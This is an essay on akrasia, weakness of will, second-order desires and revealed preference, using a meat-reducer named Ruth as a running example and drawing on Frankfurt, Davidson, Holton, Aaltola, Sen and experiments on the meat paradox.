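# Akrasia, Second-Order Desires and People Who Want to Eat Less Meat

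## What it means to want to eat less meat and not do it

Many people who eat meat say they want to eat less of it, and many of them go on eating it. In Eating Better's *Public attitudes survey 2025* (2025), 66% of 1,733 UK adults were open to eating less, counting the 27% who answered "maybe". Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a person can knowingly choose what she thinks is worse, a choice they call akrasia. Economists have often started with what a person buys and asked what ranking of options would fit it. The problem now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that acts for somebody needs some account of what that person values, and what people say often conflicts with what they buy.

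Suppose Ruth eats meat most days. On Monday she tells a friend that she wants to eat less of it, and she does intend to cut down over the coming weeks. On Friday evening she goes out with colleagues, sees both a bean chilli and a burger on the menu, and orders the burger, which she regrets the next day.

The story leaves open whether Ruth gave in, changed her mind at the table or never cared much to begin with. Much of the difficulty comes from the verb "want". In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) complained that we learn little from being told only that someone wants to do something. This can be true of a person who feels nothing at the prospect, who doesn't know he wants it, or even who would rather die than do it. So Ruth's friend learned little from her remark on Monday, which could reflect at least five states of mind.

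| State | What Ruth could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| First-order desire | "I'd like to eat less meat." |
| Second-order desire | "I wish I didn't crave burgers." |
| Judgment | "All things considered, eating less meat is the best thing for me to do." |
| Intention | "I'm going to eat less meat this month." |
| Resolution | "No meat before Saturday, even if everyone else orders it." |

### How the five states come apart

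A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action. Ruth's desire for a burger is one. Her desire to eat less meat is also first-order, even though it is the more sober of the two, because its object is still something she does. Having that desire doesn't imply that it is strong. Frankfurt pointed out that someone can want to do one thing while strongly preferring to do another. He used the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act, which on Friday was Ruth's desire for the burger.

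A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and might even make sure he can't. Similarly, a food writer could want to feel a vegetarian's disgust at meat just to describe it well, without wanting to eat any less meat.

Frankfurt distinguished these cases from second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Ruth has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to eat less meat to determine what she orders at a restaurant. She must already have that desire, because otherwise it could not determine her order. But she need not mind having the craving for meat, as long as she wants not to act on it.

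A person can have a second-order volition without judging what is best. Frankfurt allowed that people can form these volitions capriciously, and that they need not have anything to do with morality. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson distinguished desiring a thing from valuing it. He gave the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no value in the injury.

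Ruth's choice of the burger over the chilli is puzzling only if she thinks the chilli is better overall, not just healthier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a man named Jimmy chooses chocolate mousse over dry cereal while knowing that the cereal is healthier. His choice is not puzzling, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered.

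An intention settles what a person is going to do, and people can form one without judging what is best. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Holton observed that people often choose when they are indifferent between the options, can't compare them, or don't have time to work out which is better. If Ruth decided to eat less meat this month because her sister was doing it, she would have a real intention but would have made hardly any judgment about what is best.

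A resolution is an intention that a person forms to withstand a temptation she expects. In Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and goes to another on a whim is at worst fickle, but someone who drops a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat is open to more serious criticism. In Holton's later account, as Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) describes it, a resolution is a pair of intentions, one about the action and a second-order one that protects the first. Liberman doubts that this helps, since temptation could wear down the protecting intention just as easily. Either way, Ruth's plan to eat less meat this month is only an intention until she pictures Friday's menu and decides beforehand what she will do about it.

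Now suppose Ruth wants to eat less meat because of her cholesterol. Health is a common reason, and flexitarians and meat reducers both cite it as a major motive, according to earlier research summarized in *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*. Ruth judges that eating less meat is best for her, intends to do it, and may have resolved to do it. But she has no wish to lose her taste for meat. She would refuse a pill that made burgers taste of cardboard, because she looks forward to burgers and only plans to eat fewer of them.

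The reverse is possible too. Another Ruth might think of the slaughterhouse with every bite of meat and hate that she still enjoys it, yet have no plan to stop. Both women would say they want to eat less meat, so a questionnaire with a single question about this would group them together.

### Akrasia and broken resolutions

Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against what one judges, at that moment, to be best. Donald Davidson's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has three conditions: the person acts intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Ruth clearly meets the first two, since she meant to order the burger and could see the chilli on the menu.

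The third condition is the difficult one, because she must still hold the judgment when she orders. If she thought on Monday that the chilli would be better, but by Friday evening thought that a burger with colleagues was the best option, then she changed her mind, which is not akrasia. Regret on Saturday does not settle which happened, because she might be just as sorry if her judgment had changed on Friday and changed back overnight as she would be if she had acted against it.

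Holton's own example is a man who is convinced that all the arguments favor giving up meat and that he should do so, but who keeps eating it. The man is akratic. Weakness of will, in Holton's sense, is giving up too readily a resolution that one made to withstand temptation, whether or not one's judgment has changed. Holton would therefore call the man weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing, but not if he admits without shame that he never intended to stop.

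The words "too readily" matter because dropping a resolution is sometimes reasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and then drinks after one terrible day isn't being weak, and would be at fault for stubbornly holding out. Likewise, Ruth could sensibly drop her resolution if she had eaten nothing since breakfast and found that everything the restaurant served contained meat.

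Holton first offered this as what ordinary speakers mean by "weakness of will", but later withdrew the claim. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May (2010) asked people about cases and concluded that the everyday notion is a loose cluster. People are more likely to call someone weak-willed for acting against their judgment or breaking a resolution, but neither is enough by itself, and it also matters whether the act is morally good or bad. Holton's sense is therefore a technical one, useful because it separates a conflict with what Ruth thinks now from a conflict with what she resolved earlier. She could order the burger while thinking the chilli better, without ever having resolved anything. Or she could have made a resolution on Monday and talked herself out of it by the time the waiter arrived, in which case she is weak-willed but not akratic.

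### Endorsement, revealed preference and some related terms

A person endorses a desire when she sides with it on reflection, rather than merely having it. Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. The desire to take the drug and the desire to refrain are both his, but he sides with the second. Ruth endorses her wish to eat less meat if, after thinking it over, she sides with it against the craving. Philosophers disagree about what siding with a desire consists in. For Frankfurt it is a second-order volition, while Watson explains it by what the person values.

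A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to states of mind, though few economists went that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. On the simplest rule, one option counts as at least as good as another for Ruth if she ever chooses it when she could have had the other. Because she ordered the burger on Friday, it counts as at least as good as the chilli. If she orders the chilli from the same menu on Tuesday, the chilli also counts as at least as good as the burger, so she is classed as indifferent between them, regardless of her regret on Saturday.

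Present bias could be one reason her ranking flips between Monday and Friday. It is the tendency to give extra weight to what is immediate, which leads people to reverse their earlier plans when the moment comes. A standard example is someone who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. When day 50 arrives, she switches and takes the one apple.

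A person who foresees this can use a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalizes her later choices. Ruth might hand her friend £50 to give away if Ruth eats meat before Saturday. The intention-behavior gap is the difference between what people say they intend to do and what they then do. If Ruth plans to eat meat at two meals in a week and eats it at five, her gap is three meals.

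### Vegetarians, flexitarians and reducetarians

Ruth is a meat reducer, which means she eats meat and intends to eat less. She is neither a vegetarian nor a flexitarian as the polling company YouGov defines those terms. Our World in Data's *What share of people say they are vegetarian, vegan, or flexitarian?* (2022) reproduces YouGov's definitions: a vegetarian eats no meat, poultry, game, fish or shellfish, and a flexitarian is mainly vegetarian but occasionally eats meat or fish.

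"Flexitarian" presumably joins "flexible" to "vegetarian". According to Faunalytics' *What Does The Term “Flexitarian” Really Mean?*, the word's earliest known use is in a 1981 newspaper advertisement for a cooking course, which did not explain the term, and an Oxford dictionary added it in 2014. Its meaning has since shifted from people who hardly ever eat meat towards people who are merely willing to eat less. In the Australian studies that *Vegetarianísh* lists, definitions of flexitarians and semi-vegetarians range from eating meat at most once a week to just "eating less meat".

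Wendler, Sundet and Volden (2026), in *Who are we talking about when we talk about flexitarians?*, found no agreed definition of "flexitarian" and warned that loose definitions include people who eat meat often. Estimates of how many people are flexitarians range from 11% to 66%, depending on the method. Some researchers count anyone who says they are trying to cut down, whether or not they do, so they would count Ruth despite the burger.

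"Reducetarian" is a newer word. In 2014, Brian Kateman, an American who had nearly stopped eating meat, was having lunch with his friend Tyler Alterman, who noticed his chicken salad and asked whether he wasn't a vegetarian. They coined the word because the existing ones seemed either to imply that people were cheating or, like "flexitarian", to describe a fixed state, with no encouragement to eat even less. Kateman told Time that it mainly describes someone who eats far too many animal products and has decided to cut back. Somebody who goes from 200 pounds of meat a year to 180 is a reducetarian but not close to being a flexitarian. Vegetarians also count, since they have reduced their meat to zero. The word describes a change in how much someone eats, whereas "vegetarian" describes a rule about what to eat. Ruth has decided to eat less meat, but she may not have started.

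### Two questions about the burger

When Ruth orders meat on Friday evening, the explanation could be akrasia, a change of judgment, a resolution given up too easily, or a wish that was weak all along.

The other question is what someone acting for her should do. Suppose she lets an AI system order her Friday dinners. It has her message to her friend, a year of restaurant receipts and a regretful note she wrote on Saturday morning. Which of her attitudes should it treat as her values?

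There are four views of what it means that Ruth wants to eat less meat but still eats burgers. One is that eating them is weakness of will, a failure by her own standards. Another is that people value what they endorse, so her considered wish to eat less meat counts for more than her craving. A third is that people value what they choose, so a year of burgers is better evidence of what matters to Ruth than anything she tells her friend. The fourth is that neither the wish nor the choice is automatically authoritative, since either can be mistaken.

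## The view that meat eating is weakness of will

On this view, Ruth ordered the burger while still thinking the chilli was the better choice, and many other people do the same. They accept that farms treat animals badly, or that eating less meat would be good for them. They know the chilli is on the menu and can afford it.

Nothing forces them, either. The philosopher J. L. Austin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. He gives in to temptation, but he doesn't lose control or wolf the ice cream down. Ruth was just as calm. She read the menu, chatted until the waiter came, and then ordered the burger. If nothing compelled her and she hadn't changed her mind, it seems she must have acted against her own judgment.

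### Omnivore's akrasia

The philosopher Elisa Aaltola (2019), in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore’s Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, describes a form of akrasia that concerns animals in particular. A person has "omnivore's akrasia" if she meets three conditions:

- She believes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to harm or kill animals for secondary reasons.
- She takes this to imply that eating many, most or all animal products is morally indefensible.
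- She goes on eating those products, even when she has access to alternatives.

Many people who say they love animals don't meet the middle condition. Someone may think cruelty is wrong but believe that the farms supplying her supermarket treat their animals well. She may be misinformed, but she isn't acting against her judgment. Whether eating meat is akratic also depends on what the person objects to. If she objects only to factory farming, eating factory-farmed chicken is akratic for her, but eating venison is not.

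Psychologists usually discuss a broader phenomenon, the "meat paradox", in which people care about animals but also eat them. According to Aaltola, the meat paradox may involve going against only a feeling, whereas omnivore's akrasia involves going against one's reason. A man who feels affection for lambs and regularly eats them is a case of the meat paradox, even if it has never occurred to him that eating lamb is wrong.

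Aaltola exempts people who think their eating agrees with their feelings and reasoning, such as those who believe that killing animals for food is justified. She doesn't think akratic omnivores are wicked. She says that most people, including herself, are akratic about something.

If Ruth wants to eat less meat because of her cholesterol, she could be akratic, but she could not have omnivore's akrasia. From here on, Ruth wants to eat less meat because she thinks that cows suffer on farms and that this makes it wrong to order a burger when she could order a meatless chilli.

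Aaltola draws on four philosophers to explain why Ruth would order the burger anyway, though none of them had much sympathy for the cause of animals. In Plato's *Protagoras*, people go wrong because they misjudge the size of pleasures and pains. They overeat, for example, because a small pleasure now looks larger than a great pain later. The remedy is an art of measurement that works like arithmetic. Aaltola adds that meat eaters often don't count the animal's pain at all. If Ruth counted it, she would be weighing ten minutes with a burger against months of a cow's life.

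In the same dialogue, Socrates denies that anyone ever acts against what he believes to be best, and he explains apparent cases as bad measurement. Someone who has measured badly thinks, for the moment, that the burger is the better choice. Socrates' explanation therefore fits Ruth better if she changed her mind than if she is akratic.

Aristotle's account is more helpful. His akratic person knows what he ought to do but is too overcome by passion to do it, though he still doesn't believe he should pursue such pleasures without restraint. Aristotle compares him to a drunk and to someone having an epileptic seizure. In Ruth's case the passion might be a craving for beef, but Aaltola also mentions the desire to fit in and the happiness of a shared meal, which seem at least as likely on a Friday with colleagues. Aaltola thinks Aristotle is too hard on the akratic person, because a society that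 tells people both to love animals and to eat them is partly responsible. Her Aristotelian remedy is temperance, which means learning to enjoy restraint so that this enjoyment can offset the craving.

Descartes attributed akrasia to wandering attention and a will that is not generous enough, meaning not ready enough to put the good of others before one's own. Aaltola suggests that concern for animals often stays theoretical for these reasons. A shopper believes that animals matter, but buys meat on impulse or tells himself that one person's purchases make no difference. Spinoza blamed opinions that people absorb from others and that stir up misleading emotions. His cure was to step back and see things as parts of nature as a whole, which he thought was joyful. If this worked for Ruth, she would no longer think of the chilli as a sacrifice.

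### Why Aaltola prefers moral training to nudging

A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any. A restaurant might make its vegetarian dishes easier to see on the menu, and in one study that Aaltola cites, this raised their popularity by 40 percent. She accepts that nudges work and notes that they work best on people who already hold the relevant value. This makes them well suited to akratic people such as Ruth.

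Aaltola still objects to relying on them, for two reasons. One is that the meat industry can use the same methods, and animal campaigners are unlikely to beat it at manipulation. The other is that nudging treats people as creatures to steer, when they can also deliberately align their choices with their values. Her "cultivation argument" is that we should strengthen this capacity through self-knowledge, self-control, temperance, generosity and empathy. She wants both nudging and cultivation, but thinks cultivation matters more.

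The objection about industry is a good reason not to depend on nudges alone. But Aaltola's evidence that nudges change what people order is much stronger than her evidence that training in temperance would. She cites research connecting moral judgment with executive function, the set of abilities that includes planning and inhibiting impulses, but notes that hardly anyone has studied how executive function relates to the meat paradox. Her preference for cultivation rests mostly on a view about what people ought to become, so someone who only wants Ruth to eat fewer burgers could reasonably start by changing the menu.

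### How akrasia is possible at all

All of this assumes that people can freely act against their own judgment, which the philosopher R. M. Hare denied, as Socrates had. Donald Davidson was certain that they can. In a 1970 paper he tried to explain why it nevertheless looks impossible, and traced the trouble to two plausible principles. Applied to Ruth, they are:

1. If Ruth wants to order the chilli more than she wants to order the burger, and believes she is free to order either, then she will order the chilli if she intentionally orders either of them.
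2. If Ruth judges that it would be better to order the chilli than the burger, then she wants to order the chilli more.

The link between wanting and doing is hard to give up, because what people do when they are free to choose is much of the evidence for what they want most. The link between judging and wanting is plausible too. Without it, thinking the chilli is the best choice would be like thinking a certain stone is the roundest one nearby, and nobody is puzzled when a person who thinks that picks up a different stone. But together the principles imply that if Ruth judges the chilli better and intentionally orders one of the two, she orders the chilli. She intentionally ordered the burger, so apparently she can't have judged the chilli better.

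Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered" in his definition of akrasia. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Ruth begins with judgments based on single considerations, which Davidson called prima facie judgments. The chilli is better in light of how cows live. The burger is better in light of its taste, and also in light of what everyone else is having. None of these judgments settles the question, because if each did, Ruth would have to conclude both that the chilli is better and that the burger is.

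She then takes the considerations together and judges that, in light of the cows, the taste and the company, the chilli is better. Once she has included everything she thinks relevant, this is her all-things-considered judgment. However, it still only relates the chilli to a set of reasons. The encyclopedia compares this with Hercule Poirot noticing that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, but not yet concluding that Mustard did it.

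The last stage is an unconditional judgment that the chilli is better, and the second principle ties this kind of judgment to wanting. Ruth sees that her reasons favor the chilli, but she doesn't make the unconditional judgment, and she orders the burger. In Tappolet's encyclopedia entry on weakness of will, Davidson's akratic person goes further and judges unconditionally that the option with weaker reasons is better. On either reading, both principles are true and Ruth is still akratic by Davidson's definition.

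Ruth hasn't contradicted herself, any more than Poirot would if he hesitated to accuse Mustard. But on Davidson's view she is irrational, because she violates what he called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The burger's taste gives her a reason to order it, but she has no reason to order it despite all the reasons she sees for choosing the chilli, so she can't fully make sense of what she is doing.

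Many philosophers think that Davidson left out the most important cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam stopped short of an unconditional judgment. If Ruth's sister were at the table and asked her a similar question, Ruth could easily reply, "No, the chilli's better. I'm having the burger." If she meant it, Davidson would have to say that she was mistaken about her own mind.

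Later philosophers allowed for cases like Sam's by treating judging and wanting as less closely linked. Alfred Mele argued that the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly a person rates its object, for instance because the object is close at hand. That seems right for a restaurant where people at the next table are already eating burgers. But if Ruth's desire has so little to do with what she thinks of the burger, it is less clear that she orders it freely.

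Gary Watson pressed this worry by asking why the akratic person doesn't resist. If Ruth chose not to resist, or decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, then she changed her mind about what to do. If she underestimated the effort, she made a mistake, but a different one from akrasia. Watson concluded that weak people can't resist at the time, and are at fault for not having developed normal self-control. This would support Aaltola's emphasis on training. But it is hard to believe that Ruth couldn't have ordered the chilli, since she would surely have done so if somebody had offered her £100.

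### Holton's account of how resolutions fail

Holton's account avoids this puzzle because, in his sense, a person is weak-willed if she drops a resolution too readily, whatever she now judges best. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he describes three ways temptation can defeat a resolution.

| What the desire does | What Ruth might think or say on Friday |
|---|---|
| Overwhelms her judgment | "The chilli would be better, but I'm having the burger." |
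| Corrupts her judgment | "It's been an awful week, and cows barely notice anything anyway." |
| Moves her before she judges | "Same for me, please." |

Only the overwhelmed Ruth is akratic. In the corrupted case she does what she now thinks best, although she would not have thought so in a cooler moment. Holton would call her weak-willed in all three cases, assuming she had resolved on Monday to eat no meat that evening and it was unreasonable to drop the resolution.

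Holton thinks the trouble usually starts when a person reopens the question. Ruth can remind herself of her resolution fairly safely, but suspending it while she checks whether it is still a good idea is much riskier. Holton compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell and get one cookie immediately or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies did far worse than those who could not. Many of the best at waiting covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller found that thinking about the reward for waiting could also make children give in, because under temptation they judged that reward less valuable. This happened only when the two rewards were fairly close in value.

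Karniol and Miller's finding is a small example of a shift in judgment, and it suggests that Ruth should not review her reasons for avoiding beef while reading the menu. Aaltola advises nearly the opposite. She wants people to encounter reminders of animals where they buy and eat meat, and she cites studies in which such reminders made meat less appealing.

A new belief about cows can be a good reason to drop a resolution. If Ruth became convinced that cows don't suffer, Holton would not call her weak-willed for ordering the burger, even if her new belief was unreasonable. He makes an exception when the belief is a rationalization caused by her craving.

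The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that someone who breaks a resolution while staying clear-headed about her reasons is usually more rational than someone who breaks it and makes up an excuse. If akrasia is the gravest kind of practical irrationality, Ruth could avoid it by persuading herself that the burger is fine, which McIntyre finds implausible.

Another possibility arises only when plans are loose, as most meat reducers' plans are. Holton describes a smoker who wants to quit soon but, whenever there is a cigarette in front of her, prefers to smoke it. Her preferences don't conflict, because she can smoke this cigarette and still quit soon. She has a strong motive to refuse it only if she believes that refusing it will lead her to quit and that smoking it means she never will.

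Ruth has even more leeway, since she never planned to give up meat entirely. If her only plan is to eat less of it this month, she can have a burger tonight and keep to the plan. If she also thinks one burger is acceptable as long as she cuts down overall, ordering it goes against neither her judgment nor a resolution. Among people who want to eat less meat, the view that meat eating is weakness of will therefore covers only those who object to the particular meal or have resolved to do without it.

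### What people think of the cow when they are about to eat it

For people who object to the meal, whether akrasia or Holton's account fits depends on what they think when they order and eat. Several psychologists have measured something close to this.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced the mental states they attributed to the cow, but only indirectly. Because participants answered the questions after eating, the results don't show what they were thinking when they started to eat the beef.

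In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked 128 Australian students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much a cow or a sheep had each of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain and making choices. About 20 minutes later, the students learned that they might have to eat meat, and that they could do a dull letter-crossing task instead. Eight declined to eat meat, which left 120.

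The researchers then told some students they would be sampling beef or lamb, and the others they would be sampling apples. Everyone wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Finally, while the experimenter fetched plates, the students rated whichever of the two animals they had not rated before.

The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among the students expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting apples (4.40 to 4.38). The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = .009) and accounted for about 6% of the relevant variation. Both groups had thought about where meat comes from, so this alone can't explain the fall, and expecting to eat the meat seems to have mattered.

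In another of the experiments, 66 meat-eating students rated a cow and a sheep, one described as moving to another paddock to graze and the other as going to an abattoir. The animal bound for the abattoir scored 4.08 and the grazing one 4.30. This suggests that Aaltola's reminders could backfire with some people, who may respond to the thought of slaughter by thinking less of the animal instead of choosing not to eat it.

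Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the abattoir experiment with 959 American meat eaters. They found a standardized difference of 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original, and both are modest. Participants in both versions rated the grazing animal first, so the result could also come from a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time. The students who expected to eat apples gave steady ratings, which is some evidence against such a tendency. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the experiment most relevant to Ruth, in which participants expected to eat meat.

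That experiment gives only limited support for a shift in judgment. The average rating fell by about a quarter of a point, to almost exactly the middle of the scale. Ruth could lower her rating of a cow's mind by that much and still think it wrong to order the burger. The students also rated the animal's mind, not whether they ought to eat it. In a further study, Bastian and colleagues did find that people thought it much worse to eat the animals they credited with more mind (r = .80). But that study compared 32 species, from gorillas to houseflies, and doesn't show that a small change in someone's opinion of cows would change her judgment about eating them.

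The timing is also a problem for Holton, because a corrupted judgment is supposed to explain why a person gives in, and these students had agreed to eat meat before their ratings fell. Bastian and colleagues interpret the fall as a way for people to become comfortable with something they are already committed to doing. On that interpretation, Ruth could order the burger against her judgment, revise her opinion of cows while it cooks, and eat it with a clear conscience, so she would be akratic when she ordered but not when she ate.

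The students were not meat reducers either, as far as anyone knows, and those who most objected to eating meat may have been among the eight who left. Bastian and colleagues say that many meat eaters don't feel a conflict every time they eat a steak, and that years of explaining the conflict away could make it fade. Someone who no longer feels any conflict is neither akratic nor breaking a resolution.

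### How Aaltola could reply

If some people's judgment does shift completely before they order, they are not akratic by the definition used here, and omnivore's akrasia would be less common than it looks. Aaltola could reply that her notion of akrasia is wider. She describes the akratic omnivore as vacillating, believing one thing one minute and acting against it the next, and she follows Plato in including people who briefly fall for a false appearance. Ruth would then count as akratic even if her judgment shifted, but mostly because the word's meaning had changed. Aaltola and Holton could agree on everything that happened in the restaurant and still disagree about whether to call it akrasia.

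Aaltola's better reply is that people would have no motive to think less of cows unless they still believed at some level that harming them was wrong. She calls one version of this strategic ignorance, in which a person recognizes an unwelcome belief and also avoids it. For example, someone who refuses to watch slaughterhouse footage usually has a fair idea of what it would show. Aaltola cites an estimate that 27% to 28% of people are strategically ignorant about meat, and suggests that akrasia may be built into such states of mind.

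One result from the roast meat experiment fits this reply. The more the students lowered their ratings, the less bad they felt, although the correlation was weak (r = −.19). So perhaps they did have a conflict to settle, but it may have been with a feeling, such as fondness for cows or disgust at slaughter. By Aaltola's own distinction, that would be the meat paradox and not omnivore's akrasia, which requires them to have concluded that eating the meat was wrong.

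She could also argue that Holton has the order of explanation backwards. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the basic failure and that a broken resolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. On this view, Ruth would have no reason to resolve on Monday to avoid meat on Friday unless she expected to be tempted to act against her judgment. Holton can answer that Ruth might equally expect her judgment to change, and make the resolution to protect it.

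The most direct way to find out would be to ask people, just as they order, which dish they think is the better choice all things considered. If Ruth sincerely answered "the chilli", she would be akratic. The experimenters asked about the cow's mind and moral status, and about people's obligations to animals, but they did not ask which choice people thought was better overall.

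## The view that people value what they endorse

Suppose someone had asked Ruth, just as she ordered, which dish was better overall, and she had said "the burger". She could still insist on Saturday that the burger wasn't what she really wanted. People who think endorsement reveals values would take this seriously, because they think that when Ruth's desires conflict, the one she sides with on reflection shows what she values, even if she acts on the other.

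Part of the view's appeal is that nobody else has to judge Ruth. Philosophers who follow David Hume think a preference is open to rational criticism only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief, so they can't tell Ruth that loving burgers is a mistake in itself. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, others have argued that a preference is also open to criticism if the person would prefer not to have it, which lets Ruth criticize her craving by her own standards.

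### Frankfurt's three addicts

The idea comes mainly from Frankfurt, who compared three drug addicts. All three have the same physical addiction, and none can resist it.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and sides with his desire to abstain.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If his craving faded, he would try to revive it.

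The unwilling addict identifies with one of his desires, and withdraws from the other, by wanting the first to win. According to course notes from Pomona College, this is why Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug. The craving is his only in the way that a muscle spasm is his, as something that happens to him.

The willing addict takes the drug freely because he is happy to act on his desire for it. But he still lacks free will, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on that desire, and he would have taken the drug even if he hadn't.

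Frankfurt was writing about free will, and Ruth differs from all three of his addicts because she could have ordered the chilli, so she can't say that her craving forced her. But if she wanted her concern for cows to determine what she ordered, she can say that she acted on a desire she had sided against. If she didn't care that evening which desire she acted on, she was more like the wanton, and ordering the burger didn't go against any side she had taken.

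Ruth's sister Anna is cutting down because of her cholesterol, but she likes having an appetite for meat. Like Frankfurt's physician, she can welcome a desire without wanting to act on it, and on most nights she wants a different motive to determine what she eats. If she orders a burger on a night when she meant to abstain, she goes against her second-order volition, but she doesn't disown her desire for meat.

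In a later essay, Frankfurt distinguished ranking a desire second from rejecting it, which helps to show how the sisters differ. Someone who wants to go to a concert and also to a film will happily see the film if the concert sells out. But someone who wants to praise an acquaintance, and also notices a spiteful desire to hurt him, won't hurt him as the next best thing if the chance to praise him passes. Suppose the restaurant runs out of chilli. Anna shrugs and enjoys a burger, her second choice. If Ruth would rather eat a plate of chips and go home hungry, she has rejected her craving altogether.

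### Wanting to want the chilli

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis used similar ideas to explain value. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is another addict, who desires a drugged haze but doesn't want to desire it, and so doesn't value it. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining vividly and thoroughly what it would be like.

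Ruth values chilli if she wishes she desired it more, even if she has little desire for it now, and she doesn't value burgers if she wishes she didn't desire them. Anna wants to go on desiring burgers, so on this account she values eating them, and she presumably values her health as well. When she orders a burger, she acts on one of her values and against another. Lewis's definition doesn't settle which matters more, whereas Frankfurt would ask which desire she wanted to act on.

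The condition about imagination is demanding. When Ruth made her remark on Monday, she had neither a cow nor a burger in front of her. To find out whether she values eating less meat, she would have to imagine the farm, but also the smell of the grill, her colleagues' plates and a winter of bean dinners. Her wish could fail this test just as her craving could. Vivid imagining might also change her attitudes in ways that few people would call wiser. The meat eaters who thought about an animal on its way to an abattoir, for example, credited it with slightly less of a mind.

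Another difficulty is that Ruth's desires would also stop conflicting if she stopped caring about cows, so why should she keep the concern and lose the craving? Michael Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, dislikes it when people constantly grin, but he would readily get rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. If Ruth's concern for cows were like that, she would have no more reason to protect it than to protect her craving.

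Smith thinks moral concern is different because reason supports it. One of his principles is that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. If a principle like this is valid and covers cows, Ruth can reason from facts about farms to a conclusion about what to eat. For Smith, an act is right if the person would want to do it after deliberating in line with such principles. Lewis didn't think rationality could require people to value the right things. Smith concedes that if no such principles are valid, judgments about rightness are, strictly speaking, false. But he at least offers a reason for Ruth to keep her concern, and Lewis's definition alone gives her no reason to.

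### Preferences about preferences in economics

A version of the idea also appears in economics. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economic theory gives a person one preference ordering, which is supposed to reflect her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He concluded that anyone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage.

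Three years earlier, in *Preferences among Preferences*, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had shown how to write down a conflict like Ruth's. If "A ≻ B" means that she prefers A to B, then her attitudes are:

- burger ≻ chilli
- (chilli ≻ burger) ≻ (burger ≻ chilli)

These don't contradict each other, because the top line compares two dishes and the bottom line compares two ways Ruth could be. Still, some philosophers doubt that a rational person could have both. Suppose that "burger ≻ chilli" is Ruth's ranking once she has taken everything into account, including the cows. If she came to prefer the chilli, she would order it, which would be worse by her present ranking. So she should be glad of her present preference, unless she cares about her preferences for some reason besides what they lead her to eat. The puzzle disappears if the top line describes only what she craves, but then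 it doesn't describe a preference in the sense decision theorists usually intend.

Sen went further and ranked whole rankings. Suppose Ruth's restaurant also serves chicken pie, and that her concern is mainly for cows. Sen distinguishes several orderings that a person could have over the same options, and Ruth's might look like this:

| Ranking | Ruth's order, best first |
|---|---|
| What she thinks most moral | Chilli, chicken pie, burger |
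| Her own welfare, including how bad she feels about the animals | Chicken pie, burger, chilli |
| Her own welfare, leaving those feelings out | Burger, chicken pie, chilli |
| What she actually chooses | Burger, chicken pie, chilli |

A "meta-ranking" puts these rankings in order. Ruth would put the most moral one at the top, but she might put the one that favors chicken pie above the two that favor the burger. Sen wanted this extra detail because people's behavior is usually a compromise between morality and their other aims, so it matters how the rankings below the top one compare. A meta-ranking suits meat reducers, who need a way to say that one imperfect diet is better than another.

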